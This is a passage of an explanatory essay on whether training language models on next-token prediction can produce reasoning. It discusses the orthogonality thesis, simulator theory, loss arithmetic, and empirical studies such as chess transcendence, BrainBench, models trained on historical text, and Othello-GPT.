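4. A network trained to predict the next word is an agent with that final goal.
5. So a network trained to predict the next word could become highly intelligent, and could reason about any subject.

Step 1 is the thesis itself, and the argument needs only the weak form, that such an agent exists somewhere among possible designs. Step 2 also looks safe. Suppose the aliens in Yudkowsky's story paid people for accurate predictions of tomorrow's newspapers rather than for paperclips, at a million dollars for every bit taken off the log loss. People would know to start by studying grammar and the habits of particular reporters, and by looking up the football fixtures. If people could work towards the goal for money, then by the weak form some possible agent works towards it for its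 own sake, and step 3 follows.

The argument first goes wrong at step 4. Even if step 4 were true, step 5 wouldn't follow from steps 3 and 4. Similarly, a highly intelligent animal that eats only grass is possible, and cows eat grass, but it doesn't follow that a cow could become highly intelligent.

### What gradient descent can find

An engineer could build the agent in step 3 without a language model. Armstrong suggested copying a human brain in software as a last resort for building an AI with a human's goals. A copy of a brilliant mathematician who cared only about guessing the next word would be a highly intelligent agent with the right goal. But its existence would not show what happens when training makes billions of small adjustments to a network with initially random weights.

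Yudkowsky takes the thesis to mean that at least one possible agent has a given goal, and he adds that it isn't meant to hold for "every particular agent architecture and every way of constructing agents". Training a network on next-word prediction is one such way and uses one family of architectures, so the thesis could be true even if this method never produced an intelligent agent with any goal.

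Luke Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, uses evolution to illustrate the difference between what is possible and what is likely. A species that worked towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection would be very unlikely to produce one. He then asks whether we should expect next-token prediction training to produce something that threatens what humans want. He answers "not directly", though he thinks it could happen indirectly. He is concerned with dangerous goals, but the caution applies equally to intelligence, since a brilliant predictor may be possible even if this training process is unlikely to produce one.

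Training can be pictured as movement across a landscape, where each location is a setting of the network's weights and its height is the average loss at that setting. Gradient descent starts at a random location and repeatedly steps downhill. The landscape may have a very low point where the network reasons superbly, but training won't reach it if no downhill route leads there from the starting location. A network might also be too small to reason well at any setting of its weights, in which case no such point exists.

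*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, an essay prompted by the language model GPT-3, uses this picture to argue that final goals and general intelligence may be hard to train together. If engineers trained a system directly on the number of paperclips it produced in the real world, some setting of the weights would by definition be the best, but the essay argues that there is "no feasible path" to it. Most of what the system observed would have little to do with its score. Dogs, for instance, hardly affect paperclip production, so training would put little pressure on the system to develop the concept of a dog. The essay describes systems that learn by modelling their surroundings as more promising, and it includes GPT-3 among them because predicting text about dogs rewards knowing about dogs.

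The essay's account of the landscape is based on intuition, not measurements, and its author expresses low confidence in it. If it is even roughly right, some training targets lead to general intelligence much more readily than others. That would be a reason for optimism about next-word prediction, but it wouldn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, which applies equally to the goals of making paperclips and predicting words.

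The strong form of the thesis is that an agent's goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of pursuing it. This is only a claim about how agents compare, so it doesn't show that a next-word predictor can become a general reasoner. It implies that an agent that loves prediction needn't be harder to build than an equally capable agent that predicts for money. But if the second agent would take a thousand years to build, the first could take a thousand years too.

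### Being trained on a loss and wanting a low loss

Step 4 is wrong because the training objective is not necessarily a goal that the network learns. Training does not require the finished network to prefer situations in which the loss is low. The objective is easy to mistake for a goal because the formula for the loss looks like a utility function. It gives every prediction a score, and training improves the score.

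An agent that wanted a low loss for its own sake would prefer bus timetables, which are easier to predict, to poetry. A network without that preference could get the same score in training, because the program supplies the text regardless of what the network predicts. So the score alone can't show that a network has the preference.

Even writers who know the distinction can blur it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting human text is harder than writing it, and ends by saying that the models themselves are predictors. One reader objected that the argument supports only the claim that their training task is prediction. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* made the related point that the bare orthogonality thesis is trivially true and doesn't prove that an artificial general intelligence would have goals at all.

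The orthogonality thesis is about agents and their goals, so without step 4 it doesn't apply to language models. The conclusion could still be true. A network might learn to reason without having any goals, just as a pocket calculator gets sums right without having any. It might also learn a goal other than prediction, and the thesis would then apply to that goal. In either case, the argument from the goal of predicting text would not support the conclusion.

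### Where the intelligence comes from

Leaving goals out of the thesis does not repair the argument. The thesis would then be that training on more or less any objective can produce more or less any level of intelligence. This is a different claim, and it is false.

A network trained on a text that consists of the word "the" repeated a trillion times soon learns to give "the" a probability of almost one, whatever came before. The loss falls almost to zero, which leaves gradient descent hardly anything to correct, so no amount of further training on this text will teach the network chemistry. The orthogonality thesis still allows for a highly intelligent agent whose only goal is to predict this text, but the agent's intelligence would have to come from something other than training on it.

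The arguments for the thesis assume that the agent is intelligent. In the decision-theory formula, the agent already has accurate probabilities and a way to search for good actions before anyone chooses its utility function. Similarly, Armstrong argues that if humans can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with any goal. He doesn't try to show that humans can build such AI, and he doesn't need to, since his subject is what goals such machines might have.

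*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* criticizes the habit of assuming that a general intelligence exists and then reasoning about its goals. It proposes starting from a particular goal and asking whether anyone could realistically create a general intelligence that has it. Its answer so far is no. Protein-folding programs only predict how proteins fold, and chess engines only play chess. The post treats each case as evidence, usually weak, that a narrow training signal is too "impoverished" to produce general abilities.

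These examples are relevant, but they don't isolate the effect of a narrow objective. A chess engine has a narrow objective and is also trained only on chess. Either could explain why it knows nothing else, but the data seems the more likely cause, since a system that has never encountered a dog in any form can't learn about dogs. A language model is a better test because it combines a narrow loss with very broad data. The post concedes that language prediction has generalised further than most other training objectives, as we would expect if narrow data had been holding the other systems back. That single comparison can't show how far the generalisation goes. Even if nobody could realistically build a general reasoner by training it to predict the next word, that wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because such a mind may still be possible.

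### Two imagined worlds

The gap between the thesis and the conclusion is easiest to see in worlds where one is true and the other is false.

The orthogonality thesis could be true in a world where training on next-word prediction fails to produce a general reasoner. Engineers in this world build intelligent agents by copying brains, and they can give these agents any goal. One highly intelligent agent's only goal is to predict newspapers. The engineers have also spent decades training networks to predict the next word. These networks learn spelling, grammar and many stock phrases, but then the loss stops falling because no series of small changes to the weights leads from stock phrases to reasoning. They can complete "The square root of 4 is" but fail on any number whose square root didn't appear in their training text.

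In the other world, the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, so sufficiently intelligent agents are bound to be good and the thesis is false. But training on next-word prediction works extremely well. The networks learn to predict the answer to a worked problem by solving it, because that is the most reliable method, and they go on to solve problems that nobody has written about. They are therefore general reasoners, and any that are agents are also good.

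The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that next-word predictors can learn to reason, because it is consistent with their learning to reason and with their failing to. Someone could also reject Bostrom's thesis and still believe that they can.

### What the thesis does contribute

The thesis is still a good reply to the objection that a system with a purpose as dull as predicting the next word couldn't be very clever.

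Yudkowsky considers the objection that a paperclip maximiser without curiosity would never study electromagnetism, so more curious agents would outdo it. He replies that anyone who says this has thought of a better way to make paperclips than the agent has. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that and study it. The same goes for an agent that wants to predict text. It would study chemistry to predict chemistry textbooks, and people's motives to predict novels and court transcripts. It would need knowledge about as broad as the text, even though its final goal was narrow.

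So a narrow goal doesn't by itself limit an agent's intelligence. A sceptic about language models therefore can't stop at "it only predicts the next word", and has to identify an obstacle in the data, the network or the training procedure. There may well be one. The thesis doesn't answer the worry in *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, for example, which is about how a system would learn its concepts in the first place. An agent that is already intelligent can work out that electromagnetism matters, but a network that starts with random weights will learn about electromagnetism only if it can do so in small steps that lower the loss.

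### The prediction orthogonality thesis

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a version of the thesis for language models, called the prediction orthogonality thesis. According to this version, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objectives, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

janus derives this from the classical thesis and one further premise. By the classical thesis, agents could have more or less any combination of intelligence and goal. The further premise is that agents can, in principle, be predicted. So a predictor could predict agents with more or less any combination of intelligence and goal. It can then simulate them by generating text, so that a character's plans and arguments build up one word at a time.

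The goals here belong to simulated characters, so the argument doesn't require the network to want a low loss or anything else. Accurate prediction also needn't serve the interests of anyone the model describes. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, give the example of a hero in a story. Stories usually put enemies in the hero's way, so a model that predicts the story well will add enemies, even though they harm the hero.

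The phrase "not below" means that a powerful model can portray people who are bad at things. An excellent chess player can predict a beginner's blunders, and a model that has learned the capital of Australia can write dialogue for a character who thinks it is Sydney. Improving the model makes its portrayal of a foolish character more accurate without making the character less foolish.

"Bounded above" is a larger concession. Luke Marks repeats a chess argument for why there has to be an upper limit. If a beginner could predict every move a grandmaster would make, the beginner could play those moves and be as good as the grandmaster. A beginner can safely predict that the grandmaster will win, but predicting the moves is much harder. Similarly, a weak model can write a story about a brilliant mathematician who announces a proof, because announcements are easy to predict. But it can't write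 out a new, correct proof unless it can do the mathematics itself.

Bereska and Gavves restate the idea without this limit, saying that the model can simulate agents with "any degree of optimality". Taken literally, that would mean even a small model could simulate a superintelligence. With the limit, the prediction orthogonality thesis implies only that characters can be as capable as the model allows, which leaves open how capable the model is.

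Luke Marks proposes defining a model's power as the length of the longest program it can run, with each program written as briefly as possible. He then suggests that a simulated character's complexity and its preferences are orthogonal. It would be very hard to measure a real network this way, but the definition makes it clear that a model with little power could still simulate characters with any goals. A very weak model might simulate an unintelligent villain, an unintelligent saint and an unintelligent character who wants to make paperclips equally well.

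The derivation has a similar weakness to step 3 of the original argument. Even if an agent can be predicted in principle, a particular network trained on a particular collection of text may not be able to predict it. janus did expect predictive training to lead to very capable models, but for a separate reason: a model whose loss kept falling on new text would have to learn more and more of the patterns in that text, including common sense and planning. janus also said this could fail if some of the necessary predictions were too hard for networks to learn, or if the text didn't contain enough information to make them.

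### The dispute over the word "simulator"

janus called a model of this kind a simulator, and compared it to the laws of physics. The laws determine how a person taking an exam will move from one moment to the next, but if the person fails, nobody says that the laws of physics failed. In the same way, janus held, one shouldn't treat a character's mistakes or ambitions as the model's own. The comparison is useful for keeping the two apart, and it explains why one prompt can get a good answer out of a model and a slightly different prompt can get a bad one.

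Critics objected that "simulator" suggests something about how the network works inside. When meteorologists simulate the weather, their computers step a model of the atmosphere forward through time. A language model might instead use any mixture of shortcuts that gets the next word right. If the text asks for the product of two numbers, the network may do the multiplication without representing a person doing it. Training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the network reached them by imitating the process that produced the text.

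*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes this objection with the example of a flint handaxe. Someone who predicts how the flint will chip isn't behaving like flint. Likewise, an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes and act them out isn't as prone to them as he is. Predicting something is different from being like it, and the essay argues that it would be surprising if networks solved the prediction problem by thinking the way humans do.

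In a later comment, janus said that the original essay had mostly stated obvious and uncontroversial things, and that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. Other readers spelled out the modest interpretation, in which the text changes over time and the model supplies the rule for adding each word. This interpretation implies nothing about what happens inside the network while it computes a single prediction. The critics still had some reason to complain, because the original essay also said that training pushes a model to reverse-engineer the "physics" behind its data, which is easy to read as a claim about the network's inner workings.

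The interpretation matters a good deal for judging whether predictors can reason. On the modest interpretation, almost any program that generates text word by word is a simulator, so being one is no evidence of intelligence. For example, someone could count how often each English word follows each other word and generate text by drawing from the table of counts. This program would be a simulator because the table supplies a rule for adding the next word, but its characters could not finish a sentence sensibly.

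Bereska and Gavves defend a much more ambitious claim, the "simulator hypothesis", which is that a text predictor will simulate the causal processes behind the text if training optimises it strongly enough. Those processes include people working out proofs and planning experiments, so a model that simulated them accurately would have to be able to reason. But the hypothesis is about what training does to networks, and neither orthogonality thesis gives any reason to believe it. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how strong the optimisation would have to be, or whether any real training run is strong enough.

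## Why predicting text better can require reasoning

Training changes a network only in ways that tend to lower the loss, so a network will learn to reason from text only if reasoning improves its predictions enough to make a difference. We can calculate how large the improvement can be with simple arithmetic, once we know which part of the loss a better predictor could remove.

### The part of the loss that training can remove

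Suppose that, after some passage, the source of the text (everyone who might have written it, say) produces each possible next token *t* with probability *p*(*t*), and the network gives that token a probability of *q*(*t*). Averaged over everything that could come next, the log loss is

L = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *q*(*t*).

Adding and subtracting Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*) + Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)].

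The first part is the entropy of the text, which is the irreducible loss. It doesn't contain *q*, so no change to the network can affect it. The second part is the divergence between the source and the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's probabilities match the source's exactly. Training can change only *q*, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence.

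In match reports that read "The captain called heads, and the coin came down", the next word is *heads* half the time and *tails* the other half. A network that gives *heads* a probability of 0.8 and *tails* 0.2 has an average loss of 1.32 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.32 bits are divergence. Training can remove only the divergence, because even a superintelligence could not reduce the entropy.

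But the entropy depends on what comes before. If the report has already mentioned that the captain lost the toss, the next word is almost certainly *tails*. The entropy is then close to zero, and a network that still gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a full bit of divergence. To remove that divergence and lower its loss, the network has to do a very small piece of reasoning, combining the fact that the captain called heads with the fact that he lost.

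### What a correct sum is worth

Most texts that contain "37 × 48 =" continue with 1776. A network that has learned only that a four-digit number comes next might spread its probability evenly over all 9,000 of them, which gives a loss of log₂ 9,000, or about 13 bits. A network that multiplies correctly and assigns 1776 a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of about 0.01 bits. If the number takes up several tokens, their losses add up to the same total.

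So multiplying reduces the loss on this line by about 13 bits. If such calculations occur once in every million tokens, the average loss falls by only about 0.00001 bits per token, for example from 3 bits to about 2.99999. Training does reward learning to multiply, but the improvement is too small to notice in the average loss.

The network can also avoid much of the loss without multiplying. The answer must lie between 30 × 40 and 40 × 50, and it must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Only 80 numbers fit both conditions, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 6.3 bits, less than half of the original 13. A large network could also memorize the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorize, so the only practical way to predict their products reliably is to have some method of calculating them.

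Training can teach a network a skill even if that skill lowers the average loss only slightly. At one sum per million tokens, a training run as long as Beam's would contain about 24 million sums, and each one the network gets badly wrong produces a large correction at that point in the text. Inference helps predict many other texts, including proofs, computer programs and detective stories. Still, a network has a limited number of weights, and most of the reduction in loss comes from learning grammar, common phrases and facts.

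A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People who test language models care whether the model predicts *Kenya* next, but the loss gives that word no more weight than *rainy* or *capital*.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He is answering the common assumption that a network trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". A person can write this line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a network predicting it from left to right has to find the factors of 8,633, which is harder. If the primes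 are long enough, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

He gives a similar example with hashes. A hash function turns text into a scrambled code, and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Anyone can make a web page that lists codes followed by the original texts, but a network that predicted the page well would have to reverse the hash function.

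These examples are extreme, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to succeed at them. But they show that the loss a network could remove in principle can be far more than it will ever remove in practice. For example, the product 8,633 determines the primes, so the entropy of the rest of the line is almost zero, and almost all the loss of a network that can't factorise is divergence.

Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary case. The scientists know the result because they ran the experiment. A network that has read only the introduction and methods has to work out what would happen, which the scientists themselves may have been unable to do beforehand. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay, borrows another example from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still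 record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A network would do best at predicting the fever, and what happens to the next patient, if it had a theory of the disease.

Yudkowsky quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever for the general point that text is like a shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. If the facts about a disease determine what happens to a patient, then a predictor that knew those facts would have a lower loss than any doctor. Human ignorance is therefore not the same as entropy, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove, and training would continue to reward improvements beyond the doctors' level. A network might still be unable to make those improvements, for example because the case histories don't contain enough evidence to work out how the disease develops.

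Predicting text is also harder than writing it because writers can take their time. People can spend an hour on a verse or several days on an argument, and they can revise. A network has to predict each word of the finished version with a fixed number of computing steps.

### Prediction as compression

The connection between prediction and understanding is easier to see with compression, which means storing a text in fewer bits. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The sender and the receiver both run the same network, and for each token the sender transmits only the information the receiver needs beyond the network's prediction. This takes about −log₂ *q* bits for a token to which the network gave probability *q*, so the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the network's total loss on the text.

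Suppose the file contains a thousand multiplications like 37 × 48. The thousand answers take up about 13,000 bits with the network that guesses evenly, but about 15 bits in total with the one that multiplies. The compressed file can leave the answers out almost entirely in the second case, because the receiver's copy of the network can work them out from the questions.

This is why people sometimes say that compressing a text well means understanding it, though some compression requires no understanding. Programs that make zip files, for example, compress text mostly by finding repeated strings of letters. Compression rewards every kind of regularity, whether shallow or deep. A network could also appear to compress a file by storing the whole thing in its weights, if the size of the weights isn't counted towards the total. Testing the network on new text prevents this.

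### Why the lack of a ceiling settles little

Yudkowsky concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several readers agreed that human ability does not limit how well text can be predicted, but thought the comparison was invalid. One of them, the researcher Jan Kulveit, pointed out that human brains also make predictions, about what the eyes and ears will detect. To do this perfectly, a person would have to understand more or less everything that can be understood. A friend of his helped to analyse the data in which physicists found the Higgs particle, and so had to predict what detectors would register after enormous numbers of collisions. Neither task has an upper limit, so it makes little sense to call one harder. Humans and language models differ in what they have to predict, how they are built and how much computation they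 can use.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant the narrower claim that human-level ability isn't enough to predict text perfectly. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw this as a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one. Another reader defended the narrow claim but said the same is true of practically any task, including calculating digits of pi. The pi example shows how little the claim establishes, because a program can keep getting better at calculating digits of pi without learning anything else.

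Kulveit also objected that the best possible score on a task is very weak evidence of what a particular system will learn. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but wanting the prize doesn't enable them to do it. Yudkowsky had imagined someone who makes up nonsense words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A sufficiently powerful mind that had read everything this person ever posted might give *mongo* a probability of 20 per cent, for a loss of 2.3 bits. Guessing five letters at random would give a loss of more than 23 bits. Kulveit replied that any mind with limited resources would accept a high loss on nonsense words and use its resources on something more predictable.

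Christiano made a similar point with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on the game that wins a third of the time has learned nothing, because random play does just as well. The difficulty of perfect play is therefore no measure of the ability of a system that plays far from perfectly. Christiano expected a model to become much more intelligent than humans if its loss approached the minimum. But he also expected AI to transform the world long before that, which makes it more important to know what models learn on the way.

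Christiano thought a lot depended on how a model arrives at its useful answers. Someone who wants to know how a news story will turn out could ask the model to predict the outcome directly, or to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second way works better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the model for the same reason they do for people. Such a model can reason, but at first it may reason only about as well as the people it copies. Christiano suspected that models had some knowledge of news stories that people lack, but that copying human steps was the more useful method for most work.

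### People and models at the same guessing game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and language models predict the next token. Sixty people played an online game much like Shannon's guessing game, with one guess at each token in random passages of web text. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got 56 per cent right on the same text, and even a model with 125 million weights beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven players who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took around five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

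Some of the gap arose because people aren't used to tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. The training loss also depends on the probabilities a model assigns, not just on its single best guess. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second game the researchers showed 54 people two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was.

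They used the answers to estimate the players' perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The players had a higher (worse) perplexity than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. This result is less reliable than the first because the estimate uses only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage.

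GPT-2 small's win does not show that it was more intelligent than the players. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write much more coherent text than it does. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, but a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, including the different spellings and turns of phrase a stranger might choose. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that good predictors may still be bad at planning.

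The result does undermine a simple version of the ceiling argument, in which a network's loss stops falling at the human level because there is nothing left to learn. Small models passed that level years ago, though they were still much worse than people at reasoning. This is what one would expect if getting a sum right lowers the loss by only 0.00001 bits per token.

### Chess models that outplay their training games

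In 2023, a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* asked how well a language model trained only on human games would play chess. He thought it would devote its computation to predicting the moves of a champion such as Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to a chess engine designed to win. Another reader replied that the result would depend on how the training text was arranged. If each record named the winner before listing the moves, a user could write that White wins and have the model generate a game with that result.

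In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a more modest version of the question. They took about a billion chess games from the website Lichess and trained small networks, with 50 million weights each, to predict the game records one character at a time. The networks were given no board or rules. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

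The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. They reached it only when the program chose their moves at a very low temperature, which made it nearly always pick the most probable move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not become better than the players it was trained on.

The explanation is that a low sampling temperature acts as a kind of majority vote among the players. In a position where 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest make six different mistakes, 10 per cent each, a network with the lowest possible loss gives the best move a probability of 0.4. A program that draws moves according to these probabilities finds the best move as often as the average player does. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73 per cent, and near zero the program almost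 always plays the best move. But if the other 60 per cent had all made the same mistake, a temperature near zero would make the program almost always repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, sampling moves from the network's own probabilities can never do better than the best player. The improvement comes from how the program picks moves. Training does not reward it, because the players did make blunders and a network that left them out would have a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed to improve because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves less variety among the moves being voted on. They say they have shown the removal of errors, not new abstract reasoning.

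Three of the same researchers worked on a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which simulated experts wrote about a world of fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the errors cancelled out as they had in the chess study. In another version, the experts shared misconceptions, so taking a vote among them would not have helped, but they wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect, even when each expert knew just 1 per cent of the facts.

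The hardest version tested whether a model could answer questions that no expert could. For example, the model had to name a person's country when one expert knew which town the person came from and another knew which country the town was in. The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, and its training text included 80,000 examples of one expert combining two facts they knew. It answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut such as naming the most frequent country. When it wrote out the town first, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

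So a predictor can combine facts that nobody in its training data had combined, though it did so unreliably when it didn't write out the steps. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested Yudkowsky's example of the results section fairly directly. Neuroscientists took 200 summaries of studies that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For instance, they might change "decreases" to "increases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. The test, called BrainBench, is to tell which version is real.

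The 171 human experts, most of them doctoral students, postdocs or academic staff, were right 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On questions where they rated their own expertise highest, they reached 66.2 per cent. The language models averaged 81.4 per cent. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, rather than asking for an answer in words, so the test used exactly the ability that next-token training improves. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained further for conversation.

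The models could have memorised the real summaries, so Luo and colleagues checked for this. They looked for passages that a model predicted suspiciously well compared with how much an ordinary zip program could compress them. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign of memorisation, but the BrainBench summaries did not. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that contained the result, so they must have been using the background and methods too.

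This is good evidence that a model can outperform experts at predicting text whose content the experts had to discover, but weaker evidence that it reasons. Choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one without being given options, and the models were trained on far more papers than any person could read. Luo and colleagues suspect that success depends on many faint patterns across the literature rather than on deduction, and they suggest that the approach may work less well in mathematics.

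A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench, which makes the models' method look even less like a scientist's. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language. The experiment shows that a model can score well without ever having followed an argument from beginning to end. It doesn't rule out reasoning, because an ideal predictor would give a whole passage the same probability in either direction.

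### Models that have never read about the modern world

A cleaner way to test whether predictors can go beyond their text is to train them only on text from before a certain date and see how much of the later world they can work out. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, then measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model evidently did not foresee much, although part of the rise may come from unfamiliar names and vocabulary.

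Levine and colleagues also gave the model programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s, with a few example programs to learn from and 100 attempts at each problem. It solved some, but only with simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing only a plus sign to a minus sign. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, the edit could also have been luck, but they found that performance on the test improved slowly and steadily as models of this kind got larger.

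In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on books and records from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on 2,344 events. Its loss also rose for events after the cut-off, while a modern model's loss stayed fairly flat across the centuries. It got 27.9 per cent of a set of difficult school science questions right, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing and 51.6 per cent for a modern model with fewer weights. Part of the problem is the old texts, which came to 54 billion tokens and contained many errors introduced by scanning software. Beam's developers had more than 400 times as many tokens. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, a model learned only 30 per cent as much from raw scans as from clean copies of the same texts typed by people.

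The most interesting test would be whether such models can make a real discovery. Levine and colleagues propose asking them for inventions that came after their cut-off, such as the helicopter, the photocopier and Turing's theory of computation. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They don't report an attempt. The researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar with a model of 3.3 billion weights, trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*

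For now, either outcome of such a test would be hard to interpret. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues gave the difficult science questions to a pre-1900 model of about that size, it did no better than guessing, so its failure to discover quantum mechanics would be little evidence about what prediction can achieve. A success might come from later text that leaked into the training data. Despite careful filtering, the model with the 1930 cut-off has information about who was president of the United States in 1936 and about the United Nations.

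## What training has been found to build inside the network

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" (stochastic means random). They claimed that a model stitches together phrases from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without understanding what they mean. On this view, a model completes "The square root of 4 is" correctly because the sentence is common in its training text, and nothing inside the model relates to square roots.

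In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander replies that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He supports his comparison with evolution by adding one with the brain. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will report next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Someone who meets a tiger can predict its pounce because they learned about tigers this way, but they don't experience it as predicting sense data. Alexander thinks next-token prediction has probably given language models a model of the world in much the same way.

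Both comparisons correctly show that a training objective doesn't describe the thing it produces, but they are less accurate in other ways. Alexander calls the comparison between next-token prediction and reproduction "slightly off", because reproduction corresponds to an AI company's profits and predictive coding is the closer match for next-token prediction. But predictive coding is still a theory, and people also act on the world and learn from what happens, which a network in base training doesn't do. A bigger problem is that the comparisons show only that prediction could build something like thought, since a table of word counts can also predict text. Alexander says that the structures inside both people and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", but researchers have to look inside the networks to find out whether that is true.

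Researchers still disagree about what the successes of AI show. Quanta Magazine contrasts a paper by Apple researchers, who called the reasoning of AI models an illusion that collapses under surprisingly simple conditions, with the open mathematical problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. That model had a great deal of training beyond next-token prediction, so its proof doesn't show what prediction alone can build. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do sums but was responding to the people around it.

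### Reading and editing a network

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. To study them, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a chessboard is occupied. If the probe is accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

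The network might not use the information a probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model isn't planning anything. A better test is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

The clearest evidence of what training on prediction builds comes from small networks that had no other training. Studies of commercial assistants cover more interesting abilities, but the mechanisms they find may come from the assistants' later training.

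### Board games

In the game of Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules.

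On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

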